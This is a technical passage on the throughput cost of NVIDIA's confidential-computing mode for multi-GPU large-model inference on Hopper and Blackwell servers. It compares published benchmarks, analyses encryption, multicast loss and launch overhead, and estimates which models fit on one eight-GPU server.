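A confidential virtual machine on Hopper can have either one GPU or all eight. The eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which connect the GPUs over NVLink. The operator assigns all the GPUs and switches to one confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers both. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance.

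Protected PCIe mode leaves the links between GPUs open to physical attack. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the person answering confirms that an attacker with physical access could compromise the data. The attacker would need a rare protocol analyser and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The same person describes the mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

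Protected PCIe also restricts communication libraries to NCCL, NVIDIA's own, according to release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published in August. CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory, does not work in this mode. Serving software often relies on it for custom all-reduce functions that are faster than NCCL for small messages, so a Hopper server may slow down simply because it has to use NCCL instead. NCCL 2.26.2 could also slow applications by up to 10% in Protected PCIe mode, a problem fixed in version 2.26.3.

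### NVLink encryption and partitions on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at or near the full speed of the link, according to an answer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The feature became usable some time after the GPUs did. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still limited a confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. A user in the thread later confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

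Blackwell also lets an operator divide a server among several confidential tenants. A B200 or B300 board has eight GPUs and two NVSwitch chips, with nine links from each GPU to each switch, according to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide. Fabric Manager is the program that configures the switches, and Yin and Wang found that on a B300 server it offered 15 fixed partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. They ran two confidential machines at once, each with two GPUs, and each machine could see only its own pair. An evaluator who needs four GPUs can therefore rent half a Blackwell server, but would have to rent a whole Hopper server.

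Fabric Manager runs on the host, and attestation does not cover it. A tenant can check that its GPUs are in CC mode and that their links are healthy, but it cannot check which version of Fabric Manager set up the partition or where the switches route the tenant's traffic.

### Why sums move from the switches to the GPUs

With multicast, also called NVLink SHARP, each GPU sends its partial sums to an NVSwitch chip, which adds them and sends the total to all the GPUs at once. This reduces traffic and leaves the GPUs' arithmetic units free to run the model.

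A switch can add the GPUs' partial sums only if it can read them. On Blackwell, the switches are outside the trust boundary and carry encrypted data, so CC mode disables multicast. The GPUs have to exchange partial sums and do the addition themselves. In the usual ring method, each of *N* GPUs sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the message size. With eight GPUs, each sends 1.75 times the message size, compared with about one times the message size when the switch does the addition.

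NVIDIA's August release notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe, the Hopper mode in which the switches are inside the trust boundary. In the operations guide that NVIDIA (2025) released in November, the same functions return a "not supported" error in that mode. Programs therefore cannot use multicast on either Hopper or Blackwell, at least with that software, so its loss cannot explain why multi-GPU overhead is higher on Blackwell, although Verma and Drean give it as one reason.

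Losing multicast can also disable functions that barely use it. FlashInfer's function for combining an all-reduce with the normalization step that follows reserves its working memory through multicast, so in CC mode SGLang would fall back to slower separate functions. NVIDIA patched SGLang to use ordinary shared GPU memory instead, and Asad and Grunseid included a similar change in their tests. Nobody has published a measurement of how much losing multicast by itself reduces performance.

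### Measured speed of the links

Asad and Grunseid measured the links between four B200s. The percentages below are calculated from their speeds:

| Test | CC off | CC on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by arithmetic units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write by arithmetic units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
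| NCCL all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| NCCL all-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Short write to another GPU (median) | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The paper lists a 10% drop for both NCCL tests, which doesn't match the speeds beside it. The error affects Asad and Grunseid's argument that NCCL hides part of the encryption overhead, because with the corrected figures, NCCL loses more bandwidth than the copy engines do.

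The copy speeds are far above the 900 GB/s that one B200 can send over NVLink. They are probably totals over the 12 sender-receiver pairs among four GPUs, which would give about 764 GB/s for a single read with CC mode off and 673 GB/s with it on.

Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in a confidential virtual machine, about 45 times the rate at which one program can copy data from the CPU to a confidential B300. They did not compare this with the rate when CC mode is off. With NVLink disabled, NCCL fell back to ordinary network software and transferred about 10 MB/s, which would make a model split by tensor parallelism unusable.

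### A cost per byte or a cost per exchange

Asad and Grunseid treat the cost of NVLink encryption as a roughly constant charge per byte. Verma and Drean instead found a fixed delay for each exchange, and a similar one on Hopper, where the GPUs don't encrypt NVLink traffic:

| | Blackwell | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Added time per exchange, up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept for large transfers | 89% | 94% |

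They conclude that encryption does not cause the fixed delay, and they attribute it to set-up work by the GPU's secure firmware.

The two explanations lead to very different predictions. Take a model with 60 layers and two all-reduces per layer, which represents each token as 4,096 numbers of two bytes. Each all-reduce then handles about 8 KB per token. The drop from 185 to 156 GB/s adds about 1 millisecond per gigabyte. The table compares one decode step for 32 requests with one prefill pass over 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens:

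| | Decode step | Prefill pass |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each all-reduce | 0.26 MB | 268 MB |
| Total for 120 all-reduces | 31 MB | 32 GB |
| Added time, charged per byte | 0.03 ms | 32 ms |
| Added time, charged per exchange | 1.2–1.8 ms | 1.2–1.8 ms |

The fixed delay and the delay that grows with size are equal for an all-reduce of 10 to 15 MB, or roughly 1,200 to 1,800 tokens. Below that size, the fixed delay should be the larger of the two, and all-reduces during decode are almost always smaller than that.

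The short-write test on the B200s also shows a fixed delay, of 10.8 microseconds, so both teams found one when they tested the links alone. But the delay doesn't appear in Asad and Grunseid's tests of a whole model. MiniMax-M2.7, which has about as many layers as the example, took 5.8 milliseconds per step on eight B200s with one request at a time. Adding 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds to each step would have reduced throughput by 17 to 24%, but they measured no loss.

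The fixed delay may come mostly from launching the exchange. CC mode adds 12 microseconds to an ordinary launch on a B200, which is about as long as the fixed delay, and it also slows launches on Hopper. A test that launches every exchange separately would include this delay each time, whereas the MiniMax runs replayed their all-reduces from CUDA graphs. Neither team says whether its link tests used graphs. Timing the same all-reduce inside and outside a graph, on both GPU generations, would show whether launches account for most of the fixed delay.

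### Slower launches with several GPUs

Both teams found that launch times roughly double in Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight B200s and 15.7 with one. They held the clock speed constant so that the processor would not still be speeding up during the test. Verma and Drean found about the same overhead on Hopper for one GPU as for several.

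Asad and Grunseid conclude that the launch time grows with the number of GPUs, but report times only for one and eight GPUs. Verma and Drean found that the increase came between one and two GPUs, which suggests a fixed penalty for turning on the multi-GPU mode. They could not find the cause and say that NVIDIA would have to explain it.

Tensor parallelism makes slow launches harder to hide. Splitting a layer gives each GPU less work per launch, but each GPU still needs a launch for every function. At 31 microseconds each, 185 launches take the CPU 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 on a single confidential GPU and 0.6 on a single ordinary one. An entire decode step of MiniMax-M2.7 also takes about 5.7 milliseconds, so software that issued that many launches per step would lose a lot of throughput. CUDA graphs are therefore even more important on several GPUs than on one.

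### MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid ran their most thorough multi-GPU tests on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. They used SGLang with the CC-mode patches, overlap scheduling, CUDA graphs for both prefill and decode, and tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs. Their main test point, the one they repeated to reduce noise, used 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 concurrent requests. The losses there were 2.8% and 3.6%.

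The length of the answers changed the loss more than anything else. The last column below is calculated from the throughput:

| Answer length | CC off | CC on | Loss | Time added per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,372 tokens/s | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
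| 2,048 tokens | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% | 0.28 s |

The 1.1% comes from a single run and is probably too low. The repeated runs at the same setting imply added times of 0.73 and 0.95 seconds. On those figures, CC mode adds about 0.8 seconds for every 32 requests, or 25 milliseconds per request, regardless of answer length. Nearly all the loss must therefore occur when the server starts a request, and it becomes a smaller share of the total time as more tokens are generated.

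The same 25 milliseconds also accounts for most of the change with concurrency:

| Requests at a time | CC off | CC on | Measured loss | Loss predicted from 25 ms per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 tokens/s | 177 tokens/s | −2.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 892 tokens/s | 896 tokens/s | −0.4% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 1,703 tokens/s | 1,644 tokens/s | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 2,572 tokens/s | 2,449 tokens/s | 4.8% | 3.0% |
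| 64 | 4,170 tokens/s | 3,943 tokens/s | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 128 | 6,042 tokens/s | 5,717 tokens/s | 5.4% | 6.9% |

The predictions are close to the measurements, given noise of about two percentage points. The loss rises with concurrency because a busier server starts more requests per second, and each request's prefill briefly delays all the other requests.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to the encrypted all-reduces during prefill. The timing is consistent with this, but the amount of data is too small to explain the delay. Encryption at the measured NCCL rates would add about 1 millisecond to a 1,024-token prompt in the 60-layer example, not 25. If encryption were the cause, the delay should also grow with prompt length, but in another set of tests at 32 requests it was 19, 22, 36 and 17 milliseconds for prompts of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They found no loss with 32,768-token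 prompts, 2,048-token answers and 16 requests at a time.

A fixed delay for each prefill pass fits these results better. Slow launches could be responsible, since CC mode would add a total of 25 milliseconds to about 900 launches on eight GPUs, and a prefill pass can involve that many. Blocking copies when a request enters the batch are another possible cause. Both are software problems, so some of what Asad and Grunseid call a hardware floor may be removable.

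They also point out that reported GPU utilisation was higher in CC mode when throughput was lower, and take this as a sign that the GPUs were busy encrypting. But the utilisation counter records only whether some function is running on the GPU, so an all-reduce that is waiting for data from another GPU also counts as busy. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic in separate hardware.

### Four GPUs instead of eight

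Asad and Grunseid repeated the tests with the model split across four GPUs. At the main test point, the median throughput of five runs fell from 2,458 to 2,420 tokens per second, a 1.5% loss, about half the loss on eight GPUs. They explain that the loss is smaller because half as many GPUs take part in each all-reduce, so less encrypted data crosses the links.

That explanation depends on how the GPUs carry out the all-reduce. In a ring, going from eight GPUs to four reduces the data each GPU sends by only 14%, from 1.75 to 1.5 times the message size. If each GPU instead sends its whole message directly to every other GPU, as custom functions often do for small messages, the reduction is 57%. The advantage also disappears with short answers. At 256 output tokens, the loss was 15% on four GPUs and 14.4% on eight.

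The stronger reason to use four GPUs instead of eight is that, with CC mode on and 32 requests at a time, eight produced only 3 to 4% more tokens per second. An evaluator could use the other four to run a second copy of the model. If the two copies ran as fast together as separately, they would produce about 4,840 tokens per second with 32 requests each, compared with 3,943 for one eight-GPU copy with 64 requests.

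### Long prompts with and without tensor parallelism

Two further tests by Asad and Grunseid show how the split affects long prompts. Both ran 32 requests at a time with 256-token answers, and with overlap scheduling and prefill graphs turned off. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs. Tensor parallelism split its attention layers across pairs of GPUs, and its experts were spread over all four. Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism. Each GPU handled attention for its own requests and held an eighth of the experts.

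| Prompt length | MiniMax loss | Time added per 32 requests | Qwen loss | Time added per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

As prompts got longer, the performance loss rose with tensor parallelism and fell without it. Asad and Grunseid explain that a longer prompt means more encrypted all-reduce traffic in the attention layers, which Qwen's layout avoids entirely. Qwen still has a roughly fixed overhead, which matters less as the computation grows.

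The added time quadrupled for MiniMax between 4k and 32k tokens but didn't grow for Qwen. This is more convincing than the percentages, which would be weak evidence alone because the Qwen runs took up to twice as long, making the same delay a smaller percentage. The MiniMax increase is about 2.5 microseconds per prompt token, compared with 1 microsecond in the per-byte example, so encryption could explain a substantial part of it.

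However, the tests differed in model, number of GPUs and numerical precision as well as layout. The MiniMax result also conflicts with the earlier test of the same model on eight GPUs, where 32,768-token prompts caused no loss. If CC mode had added as much time per request in that test, the loss would have been about 5%. The earlier test had prefill graphs on and this one had them off, so launches may account for some of the difference. Running one model with both layouts and the same settings would show how much the layout matters.

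### Choosing how to split a model

An evaluator should choose the split that produces the most tokens per GPU-hour with CC mode on, even if another split has a smaller percentage loss. If a model fits on fewer GPUs than the server has, the best starting point is usually to run several copies, each on a few GPUs. Verma and Drean also recommend this, because Kimi K2.6 kept more of its speed on four B300s than on eight.

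For mixture-of-experts models with long prompts, expert parallelism with separate attention on each GPU is worth testing against tensor parallelism. It can be faster even on ordinary machines. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that expert parallelism had the higher maximum throughput in a two-GPU test with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and a single output token. The vLLM developers attribute this to its larger and less frequent messages, which should also help on a confidential machine if each exchange has a fixed overhead. But during decode with few requests, the messages between experts are small, and Asad and Grunseid warn that the slower short writes reduce performance in that case.

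Running a model on a single GPU avoids both NVLink traffic and the slower multi-GPU launches. MiniMax-M2.7 takes up roughly 130 GB at four bits per parameter plus scaling factors, so it should fit on one B200 with about 50 GB left for the KV cache. Asad and Grunseid did not test this setup.

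## Results for models of 200 billion to a trillion parameters

Published throughput losses range from about 1% to 57% for the largest open-weight models when they are split across the GPUs of one server. Most of the spread seems to come from differences in serving software. The low figures come from engines modified for CC mode, and the high ones from unmodified vLLM.

### NVIDIA's test of Qwen3.5-397B

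NVIDIA tested the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server. The engine was SGLang with the patches for CC mode, and the weights took one byte per parameter. The tests covered seven levels of concurrency and two prompt lengths, with answers of 1,024 tokens throughout:

| Requests at a time | Throughput loss, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
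| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is 4.9% with the shorter prompts and 2.8% with the longer ones. NVIDIA doesn't report how many times it ran each test. If its results vary between runs by about two percentage points, as results did in the B200 study, the variation in the right-hand column could be noise. The gap between the columns from 16 to 128 requests is more likely to be real. It fits the pattern on single GPUs, where longer prompts give the GPU more work, so the delay makes up a smaller share of the total time.

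NVIDIA also lists the change in time per output token, with a minus sign on every value. The throughput figures confirm that the minus sign marks a slowdown. At 128 requests and the shorter prompt length, throughput fell 7.5%, so each request took 1/0.925 times as long, or 8.1% longer, which matches NVIDIA's -8.1%. The other pairs of figures agree to within about one percentage point.

NVIDIA lists time to first token among the metrics it collected but publishes no values for it. It also gives only percentages, not tokens per second, so readers cannot check whether the ordinary server was running near its best speed. If it was not, the reported slowdown from confidential computing would be smaller than the true one.

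NVIDIA also does not state how many GPUs it used or how it split the model. The weights take up about 400 GB and a B300 has 288 GB of memory, so the test needed at least two GPUs and must have included some encrypted NVLink traffic. Splitting the model across eight GPUs would have been a harder test than splitting it across two.

### Symmetric memory in the baseline

NVIDIA ran its baseline without SGLang's `--enable-symm-mem` option. With symmetric memory, every GPU sets up a communication buffer with the same layout, so each can locate the others' data and read or write it directly. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, has faster exchange functions for these buffers. Some use multicast so that the NVSwitch chips do the addition, and others need only direct reads and writes.

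CC mode disables multicast on Blackwell, so at least part of the option is unavailable on a confidential machine. The baseline ran without the option, although an ordinary server could have used all of it. The comparison is still fair for operators who run SGLang at its default settings, which leave the option off, but it may understate the performance loss for those who would otherwise turn it on.

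NVIDIA publishes no results with symmetric memory on, so it is unknown how much the reported loss understates the real one. Even a small saving could matter. Suppose a decode step without confidential computing takes 12 milliseconds and includes 120 all-reduces, and symmetric memory saves 5 microseconds on each. The step would shrink to 11.4 milliseconds, and a reported loss of 5% would become nearly 10%. The effect would be smaller in large batches, where steps take longer. It could also be close to zero, because SGLang already has its own fast all-reduce for small messages.

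Asad and Grunseid provide a little evidence that losing multicast has a small effect. In their MiniMax-M2.7 tests, the same custom all-reduce ran with CC mode on and off. The only difference they name is that in CC mode the fused all-reduce function used a workspace without multicast. The function therefore seems to have kept multicast with CC mode off, and the loss in CC mode was still only about 3%. But this function hardly depends on multicast, so the test is weak evidence about functions that rely on it for the addition itself.

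### Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM

Verma and Drean measured far larger losses with Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses about 32 billion per token. They ran it under unmodified vLLM 0.21.0, with tensor parallelism across eight B300s:

| Requests at a time | Prompts | Increase in time per token | Throughput loss implied by that increase | Throughput loss reported |
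|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 118% | 54% | 48% |
| 4 | Short | 99% | 50% | 48% |
| 16 | Long | 69% | 41% | 37% |
| 32 | Long | 49% | 33% | 30% |

They conclude that the overhead falls as concurrency rises, because each step takes longer while the delay added to it stays fixed. But the prompts also became longer between the second and third rows, so the table doesn't show how much of the change there came from concurrency and how much from prompt length. In their test of Gemma 4 31B, lengthening both prompts and answers halved the loss with the number of requests held at eight.

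Adding more requests doesn't seem to help much. In a separate comparison with 128 requests, which saturated the server, the loss was 32%, about the same as with 32 long requests. A fixed delay per step should have caused a smaller loss with a batch that large, so the delay probably grows with the batch, as it did when unmodified vLLM ran on a single B300. For capacity planning on a busy server, Verma and Drean suggest allowing for about 25 to 30% overhead on Blackwell and 14% on Hopper.

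That separate comparison also tested how the split affects the loss:

| Requests at a time | Loss on four B300s | Loss on eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

The 57% loss with four requests is the highest for any model of this size, although the first table gives 48% for the same number of requests. Verma and Drean don't explain the difference. Most of their figures come from one run in each mode, and the prompt lengths may have differed.

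They attribute the larger losses on eight GPUs to more exchanges between GPUs for each token. However, tensor parallelism needs two all-reduces per layer whether it uses four GPUs or eight. Each all-reduce may involve more transfers on eight GPUs, since a ring needs 14 in sequence instead of 6. A simpler explanation is that each of the eight GPUs has half as many weights to read, so the normal step is shorter and the same delay takes up a larger share of it.

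The figures allow a rough test of this. If CC mode adds the same time to both splits, the losses imply that the normal step was 1.7 times as fast on eight GPUs as on four with one request, and 1.3 times as fast with 128 requests. Both are plausible. With four requests, however, the step would have to be 2.4 times as fast on eight GPUs, and doubling the number of GPUs should at most double the speed. The wider split therefore probably did add to the delay there, unless the result is noise.

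Verma and Drean recommend splitting the model across fewer GPUs for services that need quick answers. The percentages alone don't support this, because a server that keeps a smaller share of a higher speed can still be faster. With one request, the eight-way split keeps 46% of its speed and the four-way split keeps 59%, so eight confidential GPUs answer sooner than four if eight ordinary GPUs are at least 1.28 times as fast as four. Verma and Drean publish no tokens per second for Kimi, so it's unclear which split is faster.

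The case for splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight is much stronger for an evaluator with thousands of prompts. At saturation, one eight-way copy would outperform two four-way copies only if an ordinary eight-way split were more than 2.1 times as fast as a four-way one. That is unlikely unless the second copy of the weights leaves too little memory for the KV cache.

### Kimi K2.6 on engines adapted to CC mode

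Verma and Drean also ran Kimi across all eight B300s on SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, both with NVIDIA's changes for CC mode. They report that CC mode can increase time per token by as little as about 1% with an engine such as TensorRT-LLM, even for larger models (presumably Kimi). That figure doesn't describe the whole range of loads.

Even as a best case, the 1% figure conflicts with the fixed delay they measured for each exchange between GPUs. Over Kimi's 61 layers, that delay would add 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds per step. For that to be only 1% of a step, the step would have to last at least 120 milliseconds, and each user would receive about eight tokens per second, which is slow even for a heavily loaded server. As with MiniMax-M2.7, the engine probably avoids most of the delay by replaying its exchanges from CUDA graphs.

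A comparison with NVIDIA's test also suggests that software causes most of Kimi's slowdown under vLLM. Both teams used B300s, Intel TDX, NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 and NCCL 2.28.9. With four requests at a time, CC mode increased the time per token by 1.6% for Qwen3.5-397B on patched SGLang and by 99% for Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM.

The models also differ, but this should have favored Kimi, which uses almost twice as many parameters per token. That tends to lengthen the normal step, so any delay adds proportionally less time. The split across GPUs might explain part of the gap if NVIDIA used fewer than eight GPUs, but it cannot explain most of it, because Kimi still lost 36% of its throughput with four requests on four GPUs.

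### The published results side by side

The table lists the comparisons for models of this size that ran on more than one GPU. "Patched" means the engine included changes for CC mode. The losses for Kimi on vLLM come from the comparison of four-way and eight-way splits.

| Model | Total and active parameters | GPUs | Engine | Patched | Requests at a time | Throughput loss | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
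| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion, 6 billion | 4 B200s | SGLang | Yes | 32 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion, 6 billion | 8 B200s | SGLang | Yes | 1–128 | None to 5.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 229 billion, 6 billion | 8 B200s | SGLang | Yes | 32 | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 256-token answers | 397 billion, 17 billion | 8 B200s | SGLang | Yes | 32 | 1.9–11.1% | Asad and Grunseid |
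| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion, 17 billion | B300s, number not stated | SGLang | Yes | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion, 32 billion | 8 B300s | TensorRT-LLM | Yes | Not stated | About 1% at best | Verma and Drean |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion, 32 billion | 4 B300s | vLLM | No | 1–128 | 27–41% | Verma and Drean |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion, 32 billion | 8 B300s | vLLM | No | 1–128 | 32–57% | Verma and Drean |

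The engine is the best predictor of performance loss. Every result with a patched engine shows a loss below 15%, and every result with an unpatched one shows a loss above 25%. Total parameter count has almost no predictive value, since Kimi, the largest model, has both the highest losses and one of the lowest.

The table alone can't prove that the patches account for the difference in performance, because all the unpatched results come from one model, one engine and one company. Kimi is the only model in the table that was run both with and without the patches. The case for the patches also depends on single-GPU tests, in which moving the token readback to a worker thread brought the time per token back to normal.

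Among the patched results, answer length matters most. CC mode seems to add a delay at the start of each request, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. This probably explains why two tests of Qwen3.5-397B gave different results. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 32 requests at a time, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 8.3% for 256-token answers, while NVIDIA measured 1.0% for 1,024-token answers.

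The B200 test took about 12 seconds per 32 requests, and CC mode added 1.1 seconds. With answers of 1,024 tokens, the server would run another 768 decode steps. If each step took 20 milliseconds, the same 1.1 seconds would be a loss of about 4%, close to the 3.6% at the top of NVIDIA's range for that prompt length. Asad and Grunseid also turned off overlap scheduling and prefill graphs, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

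With unmodified vLLM, the loss is generally smaller when the server is busy. With patched SGLang and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss instead rises from near zero to between 5 and 8% at 128 concurrent requests, as the server starts more requests per second. Only unpatched engines can therefore recover part of the loss with larger batches, though large batches usually still give the most tokens per GPU-hour.

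### NVIDIA's 98% claim

NVIDIA describes confidential inference as nearly identical in speed to ordinary inference, with up to 98% of its performance, though the subtitle omits "up to". Across the fourteen settings NVIDIA tested, throughput averaged 96% of the ordinary level, with a low of 92.5%. Two settings reached 98% or more.

The claim has support from outside NVIDIA. Asad and Grunseid reached 97% with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs and 98.5% on four, and Verma and Drean's best result with a patched engine was about 99%. Their companies sell confidential computing, but Verma and Drean also published the worst figures for it, so they didn't report only flattering results. Asad and Grunseid describe NVIDIA's result as independent of theirs. The measurements are separate, but both teams ran SGLang with NVIDIA's patches, so their agreement shows that the patches work on two servers but not what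 other software would achieve.

Customers don't get this speed just by switching on CC mode. NVIDIA's benchmark needed two code changes that were not in the SGLang release it used, and NVIDIA also tells readers to use particular settings for CPU power and for assigning virtual processors to physical ones. Verma and Drean note that these requirements depart from the promise of "lift-and-shift", under which existing software should move to a confidential machine without changes. The unmodified software they ran with Kimi kept 43% to 73% of its throughput. Most of the smaller models that Yin and Wang ran at full load on one B300 kept a larger share, but still well under 98%.

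Both results hold for the software tested. An evaluator who generates answers of a thousand tokens or more on a patched engine can reasonably expect to lose 2 to 8% of throughput. With unmodified vLLM, the expected loss is about a third on a busy eight-GPU server and about half on a lightly loaded one.

The gap may also close without any effort from users. Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to move some of the changes into its driver, which would make them available to every engine.

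### Missing measurements

All the figures in the table come from NVIDIA or from companies that sell confidential computing. Groups with less at stake have tested only much smaller models. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested no model larger than 30 billion parameters and used a single H100. An independent group could repeat NVIDIA's test fairly easily, since the model's weights are public and NVIDIA lists its software versions, but it would have to guess the number of GPUs and how the model was split among them.

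The table also has no results for Hopper, although many evaluators still rent H100s and H200s. Phala (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on eight confidential H200s. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens and up to 64 requests at a time, the server produced 1,644 tokens per second, or about 26 per user. But Phala published no results with CC mode off, so the performance loss is unknown.

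With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, going from 32 to 64 requests in that test cut the speed per user from 30 to 12 tokens per second and increased the wait for the first token from 8.6 to 63 seconds for the slowest 1% of requests. The engine's settings for speculative decoding allowed only 48 requests to run at once, so at the higher setting up to 16 requests were always waiting in a queue. A server without CC mode would also have had a queue under the same limit, so this slowdown is not by itself evidence of overhead from CC mode.

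None of these comparisons covers a proprietary frontier model, whose owner has the most reason to insist on protecting the weights. Such models do run on confidential GPUs. The Canadian company Cohere began offering its own models this way on 16 September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). NVIDIA has also published a reference design for vendors who want to run proprietary models in their customers' data centers.

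Cohere charges nothing extra for the protection, but that isn't evidence that the model runs as fast with it. The company may be accepting a lower margin to promote a new feature. Each customer also gets a dedicated deployment, so if customers pay by the hour, a slowdown would mean they get fewer tokens for the same money.

Results for open-weight models may not carry over to proprietary models, even those of similar size. A frontier developer often serves its models with its own engine, which the public patches for SGLang and TensorRT-LLM don't cover. If that engine waits for every readback or issues many separate launches, its performance loss could be closer to Kimi's on vLLM than to Qwen's on SGLang. The developer could make the changes in those patches to its own engine, and a short paired test on one server would show whether they are needed.

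## Models too large for one server, and direct encrypted device access

A model needs more than one server when its weights and KV cache exceed the memory of eight GPUs. Nobody has published a measurement of confidential inference across several servers. CC mode blocks the fast network path between servers, so fitting the model on one server is worth a lot of effort.

### What fits on eight GPUs

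An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight hold about 1.13 TB. A B200 has 183 GB usable, so eight hold about 1.46 TB. Yin and Wang observed 267 gibibytes (about 287 GB) on each B300, which gives 2.29 TB for eight. CC mode barely changes these totals, since the driver's fixed reservation takes less than 0.4% of a B200's memory.

Suppose the server keeps a fifth of its memory *M* for the KV cache and working data. The largest model that fits then has

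*P* = 0.8*M* / *b*

parameters, where *b* is the number of bytes per parameter. The 4-bit column assumes 4.5 bits per parameter, because common 4-bit formats also store an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters.

| Server | Memory | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 1.13 TB | 450 billion | 900 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Eight B200s | 1.46 TB | 590 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
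| Eight B300s | 2.29 TB | 920 billion | 1.8 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

Whether a fifth is enough depends on the length of the texts. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 0.25 MB per token. A fifth of the B300 server's memory is about 460 GB, which holds 1.9 million tokens. That is enough for 57 requests of 32,768 tokens each, or several hundred short ones.

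Every open-weight model in the published comparisons fits on one B300 server, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. It is harder to tell whether proprietary frontier models would fit, because their developers seldom disclose their size. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need 2.8 TB at 4 bits, and therefore at least two B300 servers. An evaluator can plan a test without knowing the parameter count if the owner states how much memory the weights take up and how much cache each token needs.

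Lowering a model's precision is the easiest way to make it fit, but it can change the model's answers. The test should use the precision at which the owner serves the model, or the scores may be for a slightly different system.

Even a small model may require a whole server. Confidential containers run applications inside small confidential virtual machines. If they use more than one GPU, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* require the operator to assign all the server's GPUs to one virtual machine. Blackwell hardware can be divided among tenants, but an evaluator who wants half a server should first check that the provider's software allows it.

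### The network detour

Large AI clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data goes from one GPU through two network cards to another GPU without passing through either server's CPU. In CC mode, the network card is outside the protected area, so the GPU blocks its access. NVIDIA's operations guide lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported, and Asad and Grunseid report that turning on CC mode blocks it.

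The data then has to go through both CPUs:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it into its bounce buffer.
2. A CPU core decrypts it into the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
3. The CPU encrypts it again for the network and places it where the network card can read it.
4. The card sends it to the other server, where a CPU core decrypts it.
5. That CPU encrypts it a third time for its own GPU, which decrypts it.

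Three encryptions and three decryptions replace one direct transfer, and CPU cores perform four of these six operations. The detour also loses the speed benefit of pinned memory, which network software normally relies on. Some programs will fail rather than slow down. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, for example, CUDA's automatic fallback for copying between GPUs through the CPU returns an error, so software has to arrange each stage itself.

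A typical network card in an AI server carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, and large servers often have one card per GPU. A single CUDA context limits the detour to 10 to 12 GB/s, at most about a quarter of the card's speed, though using several contexts would raise that limit.

### Splitting a model between two servers

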